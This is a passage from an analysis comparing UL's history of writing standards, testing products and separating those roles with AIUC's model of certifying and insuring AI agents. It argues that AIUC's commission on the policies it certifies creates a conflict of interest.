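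### How UL separated its roles

Kvist's favourite precedent is UL, whose mark appears on light bulbs and many other electrical products. He argues that UL succeeded because insurers created it and had a direct interest in preventing fires.

UL began in Chicago in 1894 as a small electrical testing bureau with money from fire insurers. It wrote safety standards, tested products against them and let manufacturers of approved products use its mark, three jobs that AIUC also combines.

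UL didn't sell insurance, however. The insurers that backed it covered buildings, and they paid when a faulty lamp started a fire whether or not the lamp's manufacturer had bought a policy, so they had a reason to want every lamp tested strictly. AIUC's insurers pay only for the agents they insure, and AIUC earns a commission on those policies. UL's early history supports Kvist's claim that insurers can be good sponsors of a standard, but it isn't a precedent for a certifier that earns money from selling policies.

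UL's later arrangements are closer to the remedies that critics of AIUC might want. Since 1988, the American workplace-safety agency OSHA has run a programme that recognises private laboratories to certify products used at work. UL's competitors can get this recognition and certify products against standards that UL wrote, so a manufacturer that distrusts UL as a tester can use another laboratory and be tested against the same standard.

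In 2012, UL moved its testing and certification into a for-profit company, now UL Solutions. A non-profit, UL Standards & Engagement, publishes the standards, but the two are not fully separate. When UL Solutions went public in 2024, the non-profit sold all the shares on offer and kept control of the company, so it still gains when the certifier makes more money. AIUC would recreate this problem if it gave AIUC-1 to a non-profit in exchange for shares or a fee per certificate.
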